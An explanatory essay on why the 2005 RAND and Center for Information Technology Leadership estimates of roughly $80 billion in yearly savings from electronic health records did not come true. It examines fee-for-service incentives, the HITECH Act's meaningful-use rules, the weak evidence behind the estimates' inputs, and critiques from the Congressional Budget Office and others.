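# Why electronic health records did not deliver the savings forecast for them, and what that means for AI forecasts

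## Medical records, payment and the promise of savings

An electronic health record (EHR) is the computer system that replaces a patient's paper chart. In 2005 two American research groups each estimated that EHRs could save the United States about $80 billion a year, roughly 4 percent of what the country then spent on health care. Hospitals and doctors then bought the systems, with federal money, but nobody has shown savings on that scale. The RAND Corporation, the research institute behind one of the two estimates, said in *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013) that the promised savings had not arrived.

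### One office visit, on paper and on a screen

The case for savings starts with how much handling a paper chart needs. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates for Congress what proposed laws would cost, published a paper on the subject in 2008. *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (Hagen and Richmond, 2008) described the same kind of visit with and without an EHR.

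In a practice that keeps paper records, someone in the office first pulls the patient's chart from the files. A nurse writes the pulse, blood pressure and temperature in it. The doctor sees the patient and then either writes a note by hand or dictates one for a typist to transcribe, in which case it typically reaches the chart a week or more later. The doctor writes a prescription, perhaps checking it against any allergies in the chart, and the patient takes it to a pharmacy. An order for a blood test goes to a laboratory on paper, and the result comes back by mail, phone or fax. If the patient needs a specialist, the doctor sends a letter, but often none arrives. The specialist then has the patient fill in a medical history from scratch, and may well order tests that the first doctor has already ordered. Finally, the practice sends the insurer a claim with a code for each service. By 2008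 nearly every practice already ran this business side on a computer, so an EHR had less to add there than one might think.

With an EHR, nobody has to pull a chart. The doctor picks parts of the note from menus, which saves some of the handwriting or dictation, and enters prescriptions and test orders on the screen through a function called order entry. Decision support software compares each order with the rest of the record and warns of an allergy, a wrong dose or a clash between two drugs. It can also suggest a cheaper drug, remind the doctor that a screening test is due, or flag that the patient had the same blood test last week. The prescription goes straight to the pharmacy. The referral goes to the specialist with the test results and x-ray images attached, and the specialist's notes come back into the same record.

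Even when both offices have computers, those last steps require interoperability, which means that the specialist's system can import the first doctor's data and use it. A scanned page does not qualify, because a person can read it but the software cannot check a new order against it. An EHR without interoperability still eliminates the chart pull and much of the typing, but it does not show the blood test that another doctor across town ordered last week.

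Hagen and Richmond described a well-functioning system connected to every other provider in the community, and few doctors had anything like it in 2008. Many doctors who did have an EHR used it to print prescriptions, which patients still carried to the pharmacy. Many writers of the time also used "electronic medical record" and "electronic health record" interchangeably, although strictly the first stays within one practice or hospital and the second can exchange data with others.

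### How American doctors and hospitals earn their money

Whether saving an hour of work or a test also saves money, and for whom, depends on how insurers pay the provider (the doctor, hospital or other organisation that delivers care).

Most American providers work under fee-for-service, in which the insurer pays separately for each visit, test or procedure. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, paid for about 9,000 types of service under its physician fee schedule in 2024, according to *Physician and other health professional services* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* explains that each service has its own code and a weight in "relative value units". Medicare adjusts the weight for local costs, then multiplies it by a dollar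 amount that it resets every year. MedPAC (2025) gives a 2025 fee of $88.96 for one common office visit, code 99213. The dollar amount per unit was $32.35 that year, so the visit counted as 2.75 units.

Code 99213 is one of several codes for doctor visits, which range from brief and simple to long and complex. The doctor's note has to support the code on the bill, so it is evidence for payment as well as a medical document. A system that makes it easier to write a fuller note can therefore raise the bill for a visit in which the doctor did nothing different.

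Capitation reverses the incentive. The insurer pays the provider a fixed sum per patient per month, whatever care the patient needs, and the provider keeps what it does not spend. Kaiser Permanente, a large organisation whose health plan and hospitals have common owners and whose doctors work for it, is in much the same position because it collects the premiums and bears the cost of care. In the regions where Kaiser had installed its EHR, doctors dealt with some patients' concerns by phone or e-mail, and Hagen and Richmond report fewer unnecessary office visits there than in regions without the system. Each avoided visit saved Kaiser money, whereas an independent practice would have lost $88.96, at 2025 rates, for each visit it avoided with a Medicare patient.

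Medicare pays hospitals under a third arrangement, a fixed amount per stay that depends on the patient's diagnosis group. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025) gives the operating base rate for 2026 as $6,753, which Medicare adjusts for local wages and then multiplies by the group's weight. If a group's weight were 1.5, the hospital would receive about $10,130 before other adjustments. Here too, the payment depends on the written record, because many of the 772 groups differ only in whether the record shows a complication or a second illness, which moves the stay into a better-paid group.

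Because the payment is fixed, a hospital that sends a patient home a day earlier usually keeps the savings. (Medicare pays less for some short stays that end in a transfer to another facility, to stop hospitals from moving the cost elsewhere.) This gives hospitals a reason to buy technology that shortens stays, but they had faced the same incentive since the early 1980s, and Hagen and Richmond thought it likely that most had already made the worthwhile cuts. Many private insurers paid hospitals by the day, so a shorter stay reduced the hospital's revenue. Medicare doesn't automatically save money when a hospital or practice becomes more efficient, because it keeps paying the same rate until someone changes it.

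### The blood test that nobody repeats

The duplicate blood test shows how these rules interact. Suppose a doctor is about to order a test, and the EHR shows that another doctor ordered it last week. The doctor cancels the order. For the sums involved, Walker, Pan and colleagues (2005), in *The Value Of Health Care Information Exchange And Interoperability*, offer a convenient set of figures. Their paper is the other of the two 2005 estimates, from the Center for Information Technology Leadership in Boston. They took the laboratory's fee to be $40, and their expert panel put the ordering office's own paperwork and phone calls at $19.25 per test. Leaving aside any share that the patient pays, the cancelled test has these effects:

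| Payment arrangement | Insurer | Provider that bought the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service, outside laboratory runs the test | Saves $40 | Saves up to $19.25 of office work |
| Fee-for-service, doctor's own office runs the test | Saves $40 | Loses the $40 fee, avoids the cost of running the test |
| Capitation that covers tests | No change | Saves the $40 and the office work |
| Hospital stay at a fixed payment | No change | Saves the cost of running the test |

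Hagen and Richmond call a saving internal if the provider that bought the system can keep it, and external if it goes to someone else, such as the insurer, another provider or the patient. In the first two rows the $40 is external, because the doctor paid for the software but the insurer keeps the fee. In the second row the doctor is worse off unless running the test costs more than the fee. Hagen and Richmond say that such a doctor might have a better financial reason to buy more testing equipment than an EHR.

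The $19.25 in the first row is an internal saving, but a soft one, because it turns into money only if the office can pay for fewer hours of work. About half of American doctors worked in practices with fewer than four practitioners. In those practices, the person who pulls the charts typically also books appointments and sends out bills, so they have less work but are paid the same salary.

Competition discourages insurers from buying EHR software for doctors. If Plan A pays a doctor extra for using an EHR, and the doctor also sees patients from Plan B, Plan B gets the same reduction in repeated tests without paying for it. Patients also change plans, so when an insurer pays for better care this year, a competitor may collect the benefit later.

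In RAND's 2005 paper, *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues already noted that an EHR typically means lost revenue for the provider and lower spending for the payer. They expected the savings to reach payers in the long run, with about $23 billion a year going to Medicare and $31 billion to private payers. A good part of their estimate came from patients using less care, so it depended on somebody accepting a loss of income. Walker and colleagues assigned $33.7 billion of their $77.8 billion total to providers, after the cost of running the systems. Much of that total came from cheaper paperwork. Providers could in principle keep those savings, but their offices would have to turn the time saved into a smaller payroll.

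### From a ten-year goal to a federal programme

The political commitment came before either estimate. On 26 April 2004, President George W. Bush said in a Minnesota speech that within ten years "every American must have a personal electronic medical record" (quoted in AJMC's *10 Years After the Revolution*). The White House's *Transforming Health Care* set a slightly more modest goal of EHRs for *most* Americans by 2014, and listed lower health care costs among the benefits. On 27 April, Bush signed *Executive Order 13335* (2004), which created the post of national coordinator for health information technology. Walker and colleagues published their estimate in January 2005, and Hillestad and colleagues published theirs, more than $81 billion a year, that September.

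The HITECH Act (the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act) offered doctors and hospitals large payments for using electronic health records. It was part of the economic stimulus law that President Barack Obama signed on 17 February 2009. *Medicare and Medicaid Health Information Technology* (2009) sets out the terms. It was published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes. A doctor who qualified in 2011 or 2012 could collect up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years, which was about the upper end of what an office system cost to install. Each year's payment was 75 percent of the doctor's Medicare charges, up to a cap. The first year's cap was $18,000, which a doctor reached with $24,000 of charges. A hospital's payment was based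 on $2 million plus an amount for each discharge. Medicare scaled that sum to its share of the hospital's patients and paid a smaller fraction of it each year for four years.

Penalties followed the subsidies. From 2015, Medicare was to cut fees by 1 percent, then 2, then 3, for doctors who did not qualify, and to withhold part of the yearly rate increase from hospitals that did not. The hospital penalty is still in force. Under the 2026 rules that MedPAC describes, a hospital that is not a "meaningful user" of an EHR gets only a fraction of the increase.

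The Act made meaningful use the condition for the money. Providers had to use a certified EHR in a meaningful way, exchange health information electronically and report on the quality of their care. CMS (2010) said that adoption was "not a goal in itself" and that what mattered was using the records to reach health and efficiency goals. To turn this into something it could check, CMS planned three stages in its rule of July 2010, summarised in a second fact sheet (CMS, 2010). The first stage gave doctors 25 objectives, of which 15 were compulsory, and they could put off up to five of the other ten.

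The compulsory objectives listed in the Institute of Medicine's *Summary Overview of Meaningful Use Objectives* (2011) were mostly about getting data into the system. Doctors had to record at least one entry on the list of diagnoses for more than 80 percent of patients, send more than 40 percent of prescriptions electronically, and use order entry at least once for more than 30 percent of patients on medication. They had to implement only one decision support rule. For data exchange between providers, which would let a doctor see last week's blood test, they had to test at least once whether the system could do it.

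CMS left wider exchange of records and measured improvements in care to the second and third stages. It was probably reasonable to begin with things that doctors could do in 2011, but a doctor could meet every compulsory objective of the first stage without cancelling a single duplicate test. The Act helped pay for the software, but it did not change the fees for those tests or who keeps the $40.

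Nearly every American hospital had an EHR by the middle of the decade, but RAND's reassessment came earlier, in January 2013, about two years into the payments. Its researchers blamed systems that did not connect, software that was hard to use and providers who had not changed the way they worked. By then, yearly health spending had risen by $800 billion since the 2005 forecast, though that increase alone does not show what the country would have spent if it had kept using paper records.

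## How the 2005 savings estimates were calculated

For each of ten kinds of cost, RAND's researchers took what American providers spent, applied the percentage that a hospital or practice had reportedly saved with an EHR, and scaled the result up to the whole country. Shorter hospital stays and savings in nurses' time made up about 60 percent of the efficiency savings, but RAND had only six findings on those two items. Walker and colleagues instead modelled the exchange of data between organisations, and took many of their numbers from a panel of experts.

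### RAND's formula

Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005), in *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, gave the full method. Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi (2005), in *Technical Executive Summary in Support of "Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Healthcare?"*, condensed it and listed the evidence. For one kind of cost, the national savings in year *t* are

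*S*ₜ = *s* × *B* × *N* × (*p*ₜ − *p*₂₀₀₄)

Here *B* is the base cost, meaning what one provider now spends per year on the activity, and *s* is the percentage of it that an EHR saves. *N* is the number of providers in the country and *p* is the adoption rate. RAND subtracted the 2004 adoption rate to avoid counting savings by providers who already had an EHR.

The estimate for transcription, the typing of doctors' dictated notes, is the easiest to follow. Girosi and colleagues put the base cost at $7,094 per physician per year. Their eleven findings on the percentage saved ranged from 19.6 to 100 percent, with a simple average of 73.5 percent. Applying that average to the base cost gives a saving of about $5,214 per physician per year with an EHR. RAND's national figure for transcription is $1.9 billion, which corresponds to roughly 360,000 physicians who did not yet have an EHR.

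Four of the eleven findings used to calculate the average came from the websites of companies that sold EHRs, and three of those four were savings of 100 percent. A fifth finding, a saving of 96 percent, came from an analysis that a consulting firm had prepared for a vendor. Only one of the eleven had appeared in a peer-reviewed scientific journal. It was a saving of 28.8 percent, or about $2,040 per physician, at Partners HealthCare, a large hospital and physician network in Boston.

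RAND spread the savings over time using an S-shaped adoption curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up in the middle years and then slows again. The curve reached 90 percent after 15 years. RAND also assumed that a system took two years to install in a doctor's office and four in a hospital, and that savings began only after installation. On this schedule, the country would save $21.3 billion in year 5, $59.2 billion in year 10 and $77.4 billion in year 15. The average over the 15 years was $41.8 billion a year. The figure RAND put forward was the one for year 15, or about 2019, and was nearly double that average.

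RAND did not discount the later savings. Bigelow and colleagues assumed that interest rates and the growth of health spending would cancel out.

### Ten categories and the findings behind them

The percentage saved was the hardest input to find. Girosi and colleagues screened 1,418 articles and used 42 findings. Bigelow and colleagues list the 40 most important findings, which the table below sorts by category. "Potential savings" is RAND's term for the yearly savings if every provider that lacked an EHR adopted one and used it effectively.

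| Category | Potential savings ($ billion a year) | Findings listed | Reductions in those findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctors' offices and clinics** | | | |
| Transcription | 1.9 | 11 | 19.6–100% |
| Chart pulls | 1.7 | 12 | 21–100% |
| Laboratory tests | 2.2 | 3 | 13–40% |
| Drug use | 12.9 | 3 | 5–15% |
| Radiology | 3.6 | 1 | 14% |
| **Hospitals** | | | |
| Length of stay | 36.7 | 3 | 5.1–30% |
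| Nursing time | 12.7 | 3 | 10–16% |
| Drug use | 3.7 | 1 | 15.2% |
| Laboratory tests | 3.0 | 2 | 11–12.5% |
| Medical records | 2.5 | 1 | 50% |
| **Total** | **80.9** | **40** | |

The larger savings estimates rested on fewer findings. Twenty-three findings concern transcription and chart pulls, which together account for $3.6 billion of the $80.9 billion. Six concern hospital stays and nursing time, which account for $49.4 billion. This is probably unsurprising, since a small practice could easily compare its transcription bills before and after buying a system, but almost nobody at the time had measured how an EHR affected a whole hospital.

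The savings estimate for drug use outside hospitals, the second-largest item, depended on three findings, one from Partners HealthCare and two from analyses that the consulting firm Cap Gemini Ernst & Young had prepared for vendors.

Five of the 40 findings came from randomised trials, all at one large public hospital, Wishard Memorial. In these trials, chance decided who used the software, so a difference between the groups was unlikely to have another cause. A single trial there, published by Tierney, Miller and colleagues in 1993, supplied one figure for length of stay, one for hospital laboratory tests and RAND's only figure for drug use in hospitals. Nearly all of the remaining findings came from comparing one organisation before and after it installed a system, so they also included the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

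### The hospital-stay estimate

Shorter stays were worth $36.7 billion a year in RAND's model, or 45 percent of the total. The three findings were these:

- In the Wishard trial, stays were 10.5 percent shorter when doctors entered their orders on a computer.
- At Ohio State University's hospitals, stays fell by 5.1 percent after the hospitals introduced order entry.
- At Maimonides Medical Center, a large teaching hospital, stays fell by 30 percent, according to a trade magazine's article on hospitals that had won awards for their systems.

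RAND averaged the three reductions and got 15.2 percent. Dividing the estimated savings of $36.7 billion by 15.2 percent shows that the model applied this reduction to about $241 billion of hospital costs. Each percentage point in the average therefore added $2.4 billion a year to the estimate, which is more than the entire estimated savings from transcription.

The savings estimate therefore depends heavily on the Maimonides figure. Without it, the average falls to 7.8 percent and the savings to about $18.8 billion, roughly half. RAND did not publish this variant, which follows by simple proportion from its numbers. Maimonides was an award-winning hospital, so its result can show what a very good installation achieves, but RAND used it as one third of the evidence on what the typical hospital would achieve.

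RAND also had to estimate the savings from each hospital day avoided. Using the average cost of a day would overstate them, because surgery and most tests tend to happen early in a stay and the last day consists mainly of a bed, meals and some nursing. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledged this. They generally used average costs in the model, arguing that even buildings and equipment can be reduced in the long run, but for hospital stays they were more cautious and in effect assumed that a 10 percent shorter stay cost 7.5 percent less. They cited K. Carey, an economist at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who had found that a 10 percent shorter stay reduced billed charges, rather than hospitals' own spending, by 7 percent. With Carey's ratio, the estimate would have been $34.4 billion. If Carey was right, the choice of daily cost affected the estimate much less than the choice of hospitals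 did.

### Nursing time and hospital records

RAND had three figures for the reduction in nursing time. One was 10.8 percent, from a ten-bed intensive care unit at a veterans' hospital in Long Beach. Another was 10 percent, for Norwegian hospitals, from an article that repeated it from a report by the Norwegian Research Council. The highest, 16 percent, was the opinion of industry experts in a magazine on the website of the software company Oracle. Girosi and colleagues gave the three figures different weights and used them to estimate savings of $12.7 billion a year nationwide, more than six times the estimate for transcription.

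These findings are measurements of the time nurses spent on unproductive tasks, and they do not show whether the hospitals then paid for fewer hours of nursing.

RAND had no published measurement for the cost of keeping records in hospitals. It relied on a personal communication with hospital executives, who thought an EHR would cut that cost by 50 percent. The resulting savings estimate of $2.5 billion is a small part of the total, but more than RAND expected from all the transcription in doctors' offices.

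### How RAND estimated its own uncertainty

Girosi and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation to test how much the estimated total could vary. A computer drew a random value for each input from a range of plausible ones, recalculated the total, and repeated this many times. The two best-documented categories, transcription and chart pulls, had enough findings to show how much the percentage saved differed between organisations. For categories with only one to three findings, the researchers used the spread from those two, generally about 50 percent on each side of the mean. The range around the $36.7 billion savings estimate for hospital stays therefore came largely from differences in transcription and chart-pull savings among doctors' offices.

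They also assumed that the errors in the ten categories were independent of each other, which makes the total look more certain. Suppose that each category is typically off by 50 percent. If the errors are independent, some categories come out too high while others come out too low, and the typical error in the $80.9 billion is about $21 billion. If all ten are wrong in the same direction, the error is about $40 billion. (These two figures are an illustration that uses RAND's category totals, and RAND did not calculate them.)

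Errors in the different categories were likely to run in the same direction. The Wishard trial fed into three of the hospital categories, so anything unusual about that hospital affected all three. More importantly, Hillestad and colleagues wrote that they attributed findings of no effect or a negative effect to poor or unfinished implementation. This raised the average in every category that had such findings. If RAND had added one hospital with no change in its length of stay to the other three, the average reduction would have dropped from 15.2 to 11.4 percent and the savings by about $9 billion. A simulation cannot detect this kind of error because it varies the inputs around an average that is assumed to be correct.

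Hillestad and colleagues didn't regard their figure as a best case, because they had left out long-term care, cheaper billing and lower malpractice costs, and they thought newer systems might do better than the old ones in the literature. These are fair points, but they don't make the estimate for hospital stays more reliable.

### From $77 billion to $81 billion, and beyond

RAND's best-known figure, "more than $81 billion", is the $77.4 billion for year 15, when 90 percent of providers would have an EHR, plus the savings from fewer adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine). It is a different sum from the $80.9 billion in the table, though the two are close.

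Hillestad and colleagues estimated that about eight million adverse drug events occurred each year among patients treated in doctors' offices, and that a third to a half were preventable. They assumed that order entry would avoid two-thirds of the preventable events, or about two million. They valued each avoided event at $1,000 to $2,000 and estimated total savings of $3.5 billion. Hospitals would avoid another 200,000 events and save about $1 billion. (A RAND briefing later that month gave slightly lower savings of $3.1 billion for doctors' offices and $0.9 billion for hospitals.) Koppel and colleagues had just reported that an order entry system had led to more medication errors at one hospital. RAND assumed that this would not happen with a modern system and a carefully redesigned process.

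RAND estimated a cost of $120.6 billion over 15 years, including $97.4 billion for hospitals, $17.2 billion for doctors' offices and $6 billion for connecting them. The researchers estimated the hospital cost with a model fitted to 27 observations of what hospitals had spent. For doctors' offices, they assigned each physician in the country a random product from a list of 82. They estimated total savings over the same period at $627.5 billion, about five times the cost. Girosi and colleagues pointed out that the investment would pay off even if a large portion of the savings never came. On their figures, the country would still break even if it lost about four-fifths of the savings.

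Hillestad and colleagues estimated net savings over 15 years of $142 billion in doctors' offices and $371 billion in hospitals. The line under their paper's title gives these savings as "$142–$371 billion", which looks like a range, but the two figures should be added together.

RAND also published two much larger sets of numbers that are not part of the $81 billion, one of them for chronic disease. An EHR can identify patients with diabetes or heart failure, remind them of check-ups and help their doctors coordinate care, which might keep some of them out of hospital. RAND calculated that spending would fall by $147 billion a year if every eligible patient joined a disease management programme and everybody controlled their weight, stopped smoking, exercised and took medication where necessary. The researchers did not expect this to happen. Patients take their medicines about half the time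 and follow lifestyle advice about 10 percent of the time, so Hillestad and colleagues also estimated savings of about $40 billion, assuming 50 percent participation in the programmes and 20 percent of the lifestyle benefits.

Even so, they wrote in their abstract that better prevention and care of chronic disease could eventually double the $81 billion. The Commonwealth Fund (2005), a health research foundation, reported that widespread and effective use of the systems "would slice $162 billion a year" from the nation's health care bill. The scenarios that Bigelow and colleagues list produce the extra $81 billion only if about half of all patients follow the lifestyle advice, five times the rate in the studies that RAND cited.

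RAND later disowned this part of the estimate. Hillestad (2008) told the Senate Finance Committee, in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, that the team "did not estimate cost savings from such healthier patients", because preventing a disease can raise or lower spending, depending on how long people live and what other illnesses they get. That was a sound reason for caution, but the 2005 paper had included such an estimate.

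The largest estimates came from a comparison with other industries. Hillestad and colleagues calculated the savings if information technology raised productivity in health care by 1.5 percent a year, as it had in retail and wholesale trade, or by 4 percent a year, half of what they attributed to it in telecommunications. Because such gains compound, the same care would cost about a fifth less after 15 years in the retail case and over two-fifths less in the telecommunications case. Yearly spending would be lower by an average of $346 billion or $813 billion, respectively. *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad 2005), a slide briefing in Washington, presented the savings as "$5.2–$12.2 trillion over 15 years".

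The comparison is circular because it applies another industry's result to health care without evidence of how hospitals would achieve it. The paper's treatment was more careful than the slide's. It listed what had made the difference in those industries, including strong competition on quality and cost, and said most of it was absent in American health care. It also noted that hotels had bought a lot of technology in the late 1990s without much gain in productivity.

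### What RAND meant by "potential"

Hillestad and colleagues used "potential" savings to mean the savings possible if most providers had EHRs that could exchange data with each other and used them effectively. In his testimony, Hillestad said this included new ways of working in hospitals and offices, more preventive care, and teams for patients with chronic disease. Bigelow and colleagues described their results on drug safety, prevention and chronic disease as "estimates of what could be, and not predictions of what will be".

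This label was honest, but the formula has no term for interoperability or new ways of working, so RAND could not say how much of the $81 billion would remain without them. Most of the findings came from a system inside a single organisation, and it is unclear why they should measure the value of a connected network. The word "effectively" also makes the estimate very hard to refute, because anyone can blame missing savings on providers not using the systems well.

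Five companies sponsored the research, and the paper names them: Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox. Cerner made EHR software, so it stood to gain if the government followed the paper's advice to act quickly to spread such systems. According to the paper, an independent steering committee guided the work. Sponsorship doesn't prove that any particular input is wrong, and RAND published enough of its evidence for readers to check the inputs.

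### The Center for Information Technology Leadership's model

Walker and colleagues looked only at data exchange between organisations. They estimated how much it would be worth for doctors and hospitals to exchange data with laboratories, radiology centres, pharmacies, insurers, public health departments and each other, and they sorted the methods of exchange into four levels.

| Level | How the data travel | Yearly benefit ($ billion) | Yearly cost ($ billion) | Net value ($ billion) |
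|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail and telephone | – | – | – |
| 2 | Fax, scanned pages | 21.6 | 0 | 21.6 |
| 3 | Electronic messages in each organisation's own vocabulary, which the receiving system has to translate | 44.0 | 20.2 | 23.9 |
| 4 | Electronic messages in one standard vocabulary, which any system can use directly | 94.3 | 16.5 | 77.8 |

Level 4 costs less than Level 3 because it needs fewer interfaces, the programs that connect systems. A provider at Level 3 needs a separate interface for each outside organisation. Walker and colleagues assumed eight to twenty of these, at $20,000 each for an office and $50,000 each for a hospital. A provider at Level 4 needs only five, one for each type of organisation.

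The $77.8 billion compares Level 4 with a country that relies on mail and telephone. But Walker and colleagues described fax machines as universally available, which is why Level 2 costs nothing in their estimate. An office that already faxed everything would gain less from Level 4. For the country as a whole, moving from Level 2 to Level 4 is worth $56.2 billion.

The largest part of the benefit, $31.8 billion, came from the link between doctors and outside laboratories, and Walker and colleagues published that calculation line by line. The average person has 2.17 laboratory tests a year. Two earlier studies had estimated that 20 percent and 8.6 percent of tests were redundant, and the model uses the average, 14.3 percent. The expert panel thought that Level 4 would prevent 95 percent of redundant tests. Each person would then have 0.294 fewer tests a year, which saves $17.41 at $59.25 per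 test (the $40 fee plus $19.25 of office work).

The other 1.87 tests still take place, but with less paperwork. The panel put the laboratory's administrative costs at $20.40 per test, and estimated that Level 4 would eliminate 95 percent of these and of the office's administrative costs. This saves $34.18 per person for the office and $36.22 for the laboratory. Adding the savings from avoided tests brings the total to $87.81 per person. Walker and colleagues multiplied this by a population of 281 million, and by 1.286 to adjust for uninsured and Medicare patients.

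Four-fifths of the estimated laboratory benefit comes from reducing paperwork. In the panel's opinion, administration accounts for just over half of a laboratory's $40 fee, and nearly all of that cost would disappear. These opinions may have been right, but hardly anyone had built such a system, so there was little to check them against. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that they had to use expert estimates more often than they would have liked.

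The researchers tested the model by changing its inputs by 50 percent. They reported that the result was most sensitive to the prices of laboratory tests and radiology procedures. Halving the price of a laboratory test lowered the net value by $9.1 billion, to $68.7 billion. But their published example suggests that the panel's opinion mattered more. If Level 4 eliminated 47.5 percent of the laboratory paperwork instead of 95 percent, the net value would fall by about $12.7 billion, using the same steps.

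The model also assumed a fast rollout, in which a fifth of all organisations would install systems in each of the first five years and get half of the benefit in their first year. The $77.8 billion is the yearly rate from year 11 onwards, when the model assumed that everybody would have Level 4 and that the connections would always work. Walker and colleagues left out the income that providers would lose from cancelled tests, the disruption during installation and the laboratories' spending on their own internal systems. They also did not distinguish between time saved and money saved.

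The Foundation for the eHealth Initiative funded the study with a grant. According to a mission slide from the Center (CITL), it was established at Partners HealthCare "in partnership with HIMSS", the trade association for health information technology, and aimed in part to help technology firms "understand value proposition". KFF Health News' *Washington Post Examines Lobbying Efforts of Health Information Technology Industry* summarises reporting that the Center also had sponsorship ties with Google, Microsoft, Kaiser Permanente and Siemens Medical Solutions. David Brailer, the first national coordinator for health information technology, sat on the expert panel and had led the report that was the source of the 20 percent figure for redundant tests.

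Both estimates are about $80 billion, but the match looks like a coincidence. RAND's $81 billion is the saving before the cost of the systems, while Walker and colleagues' $77.8 billion is the saving after that cost. RAND's largest item, shorter hospital stays, is not in the other model. Walker and colleagues counted $20.1 billion in savings from billing and claims, which Hillestad told the Senate RAND had not estimated. The figures also differ for savings that both models included. RAND expected $2.2 billion a year from fewer laboratory tests outside hospitals, while the corresponding part of the other calculation comes to about $6.3 billion. Both teams used the same cost-benefit study of EHRs by Wang, Middleton and colleagues at Partners HealthCare, and Middleton was the Center's chairman.

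## Early objections and the path from estimate to law

Critics had pointed out most of these weaknesses by the end of 2005. In May 2008, nine months before the HITECH Act became law, the Congressional Budget Office advised Congress against using either estimate to predict what a law would save. The figure of $80 billion a year still became part of a campaign promise in 2008, and Obama was still citing it as president in March 2009.

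### Objections in 2005

In April 2004, before the two papers appeared, Bush created the post of national coordinator, and his health secretary said that information technology could save the country $140 billion a year. The chairman of the House Budget Committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, how the health department had arrived at that figure. GAO's *Health and Human Services' Estimate of Health Care Cost Savings* (2005) traced it mainly to two studies by the Center for Information Technology Leadership. One was Walker and colleagues' study, which estimated savings of $78 billion. The other estimated $44 billion from order entry in doctors' offices, and sometimes derived a national figure from a single data point. The department had also told GAO that Medicare would save $30 billion a year, but after seeing a draft of the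 report it asked GAO to remove that figure because it could not "quantify reliably the Medicare savings". GAO still called the potential for substantial savings promising.

Laurence Baker, a health policy researcher at Stanford, wrote a commentary to accompany Walker and colleagues' paper and tested their laboratory calculation by converting dollars into hours. For each test that still took place, the model's estimated paperwork savings were about $18.30 for the doctor's office and about $19.40 for the laboratory, nearly $38 in total. At $15 an hour, slightly more than the staff doing this work earned, that equals two and a half hours of work to send and receive one result. Baker told Chin (2005), in *Big electronic network could save big money*, that the numbers looked wrong to him and that the paper gave little justification for them.

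Eric Pan, one of the model's authors, replied that Baker had forgotten physicians' salaries. Those salaries might explain part of the office's share, but the laboratory's $19.40 alone would pay for 78 minutes of clerical work per test. Pan also called the estimate conservative because it assumed that every provider would buy new equipment at full price. That is a reason to think the costs were too high, but it doesn't affect how long the paperwork takes. Aller, Weiner and Weilert (2005) reported in *National computer network could lead to billions in savings, study says* that Baker wanted a more open debate about the model's hundreds of inputs. Jan Walker answered that the full 165-page study, which was for sale, explained them.

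Even people who liked the model doubted that the country would reach Level 4, where every system uses one standard vocabulary. Todd Rowland, who was helping build a local health network in Indiana, told Chin that Level 3, with a net value of $23.9 billion a year, was more realistic.

In the same issue of *Health Affairs*, David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler of Harvard Medical School criticized RAND's paper more broadly in a commentary called "Hope And Hype". According to PNHP's press release *Projected Savings from Electronic Medical Records Called Illusory* (2005), they argued that vendors had been promising imminent savings for 30 years, and that the thousands of hospital systems installed in that time "haven't saved a nickel". They thought RAND had little or no reliable data. They also objected that RAND assumed nationwide interoperability, which nobody had yet achieved.

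Himmelstein and Woolhandler co-founded Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), which campaigns for national health insurance, and they presented that insurance as the real way to cut costs. The claim "haven't saved a nickel" was also too strong, since some hospitals and practices had measured savings on particular items. But three decades of similar claims about savings were a good reason to ask for stronger evidence than RAND had, and the objection about interoperability was correct.

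Clifford Goodman of the Lewin Group, a consulting firm, thought none of the potential savings were likely to "reach the bottom line of national health spending", according to Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year*. James Walker of Geisinger Health System thought there were too many unknowns for an accurate estimate, though he expected the benefits to exceed the costs.

### The Congressional Budget Office's critique

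Hagen and Richmond wrote their 2008 paper for the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, and Hillestad and Pan were among the outside reviewers. The paper's main objection was that RAND had estimated the *potential* effect of EHRs, assuming "appropriate changes in health care", whereas Congress needed to know the *likely* effect of a law. Unless somebody changed fee-for-service payment, many of RAND's assumed changes would not happen, even if every provider bought a system.

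Hagen and Richmond also objected that RAND had left out studies that found no savings or a loss. They said this clearly biased the estimate, "possibly quite substantially", and cited two peer-reviewed papers with unfavourable results. One, by Garrido and colleagues, found no reduction in duplicate laboratory tests in two Kaiser Permanente regions that had installed EHRs. That paper came out in 2005, perhaps too late for RAND to use, and Kaiser may already have been good at avoiding duplicates. The other came out in 2001, early enough for RAND to use.

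The third problem was the baseline. RAND compared a future in which 90 percent of providers had EHRs with one in which adoption stayed at its 2004 level, which nobody expected. If two-thirds of doctors were going to buy a system anyway, only the savings from the remaining third could be attributed to a new law. Walker and colleagues had a similar problem because they measured savings against a country without fax machines.

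Hospital stays were the largest item in RAND's estimate, but Hagen and Richmond argued that an EHR would mostly move their costs to earlier days. RAND expected stays to get shorter mainly because procedures would happen sooner. If a scan result comes back on Tuesday instead of Wednesday and the patient goes home a day earlier, the hospital has still paid for the scan. Suppose a five-day stay costs $10,000, with $7,000 going to surgery, tests and drugs, and $600 a day to the bed, meals and basic nursing. Removing one day makes the stay 20 percent shorter but only 6 percent cheaper. An EHR that prevents a drug reaction would save more, because the hospital avoids treating the reaction as well as the extra day.

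Hagen and Richmond were a little unfair in writing that RAND had assumed a proportional fall in costs, because RAND had in effect assumed that a 10 percent shorter stay cost 7.5 percent less. In the example above, RAND's assumption would still mean a saving of 15 percent instead of 6. Hagen and Richmond also pointed out that hospitals often shorten stays by sending patients to a skilled nursing facility sooner. This lowers the hospital's costs but raises the nursing facility's, which RAND did not take into account.

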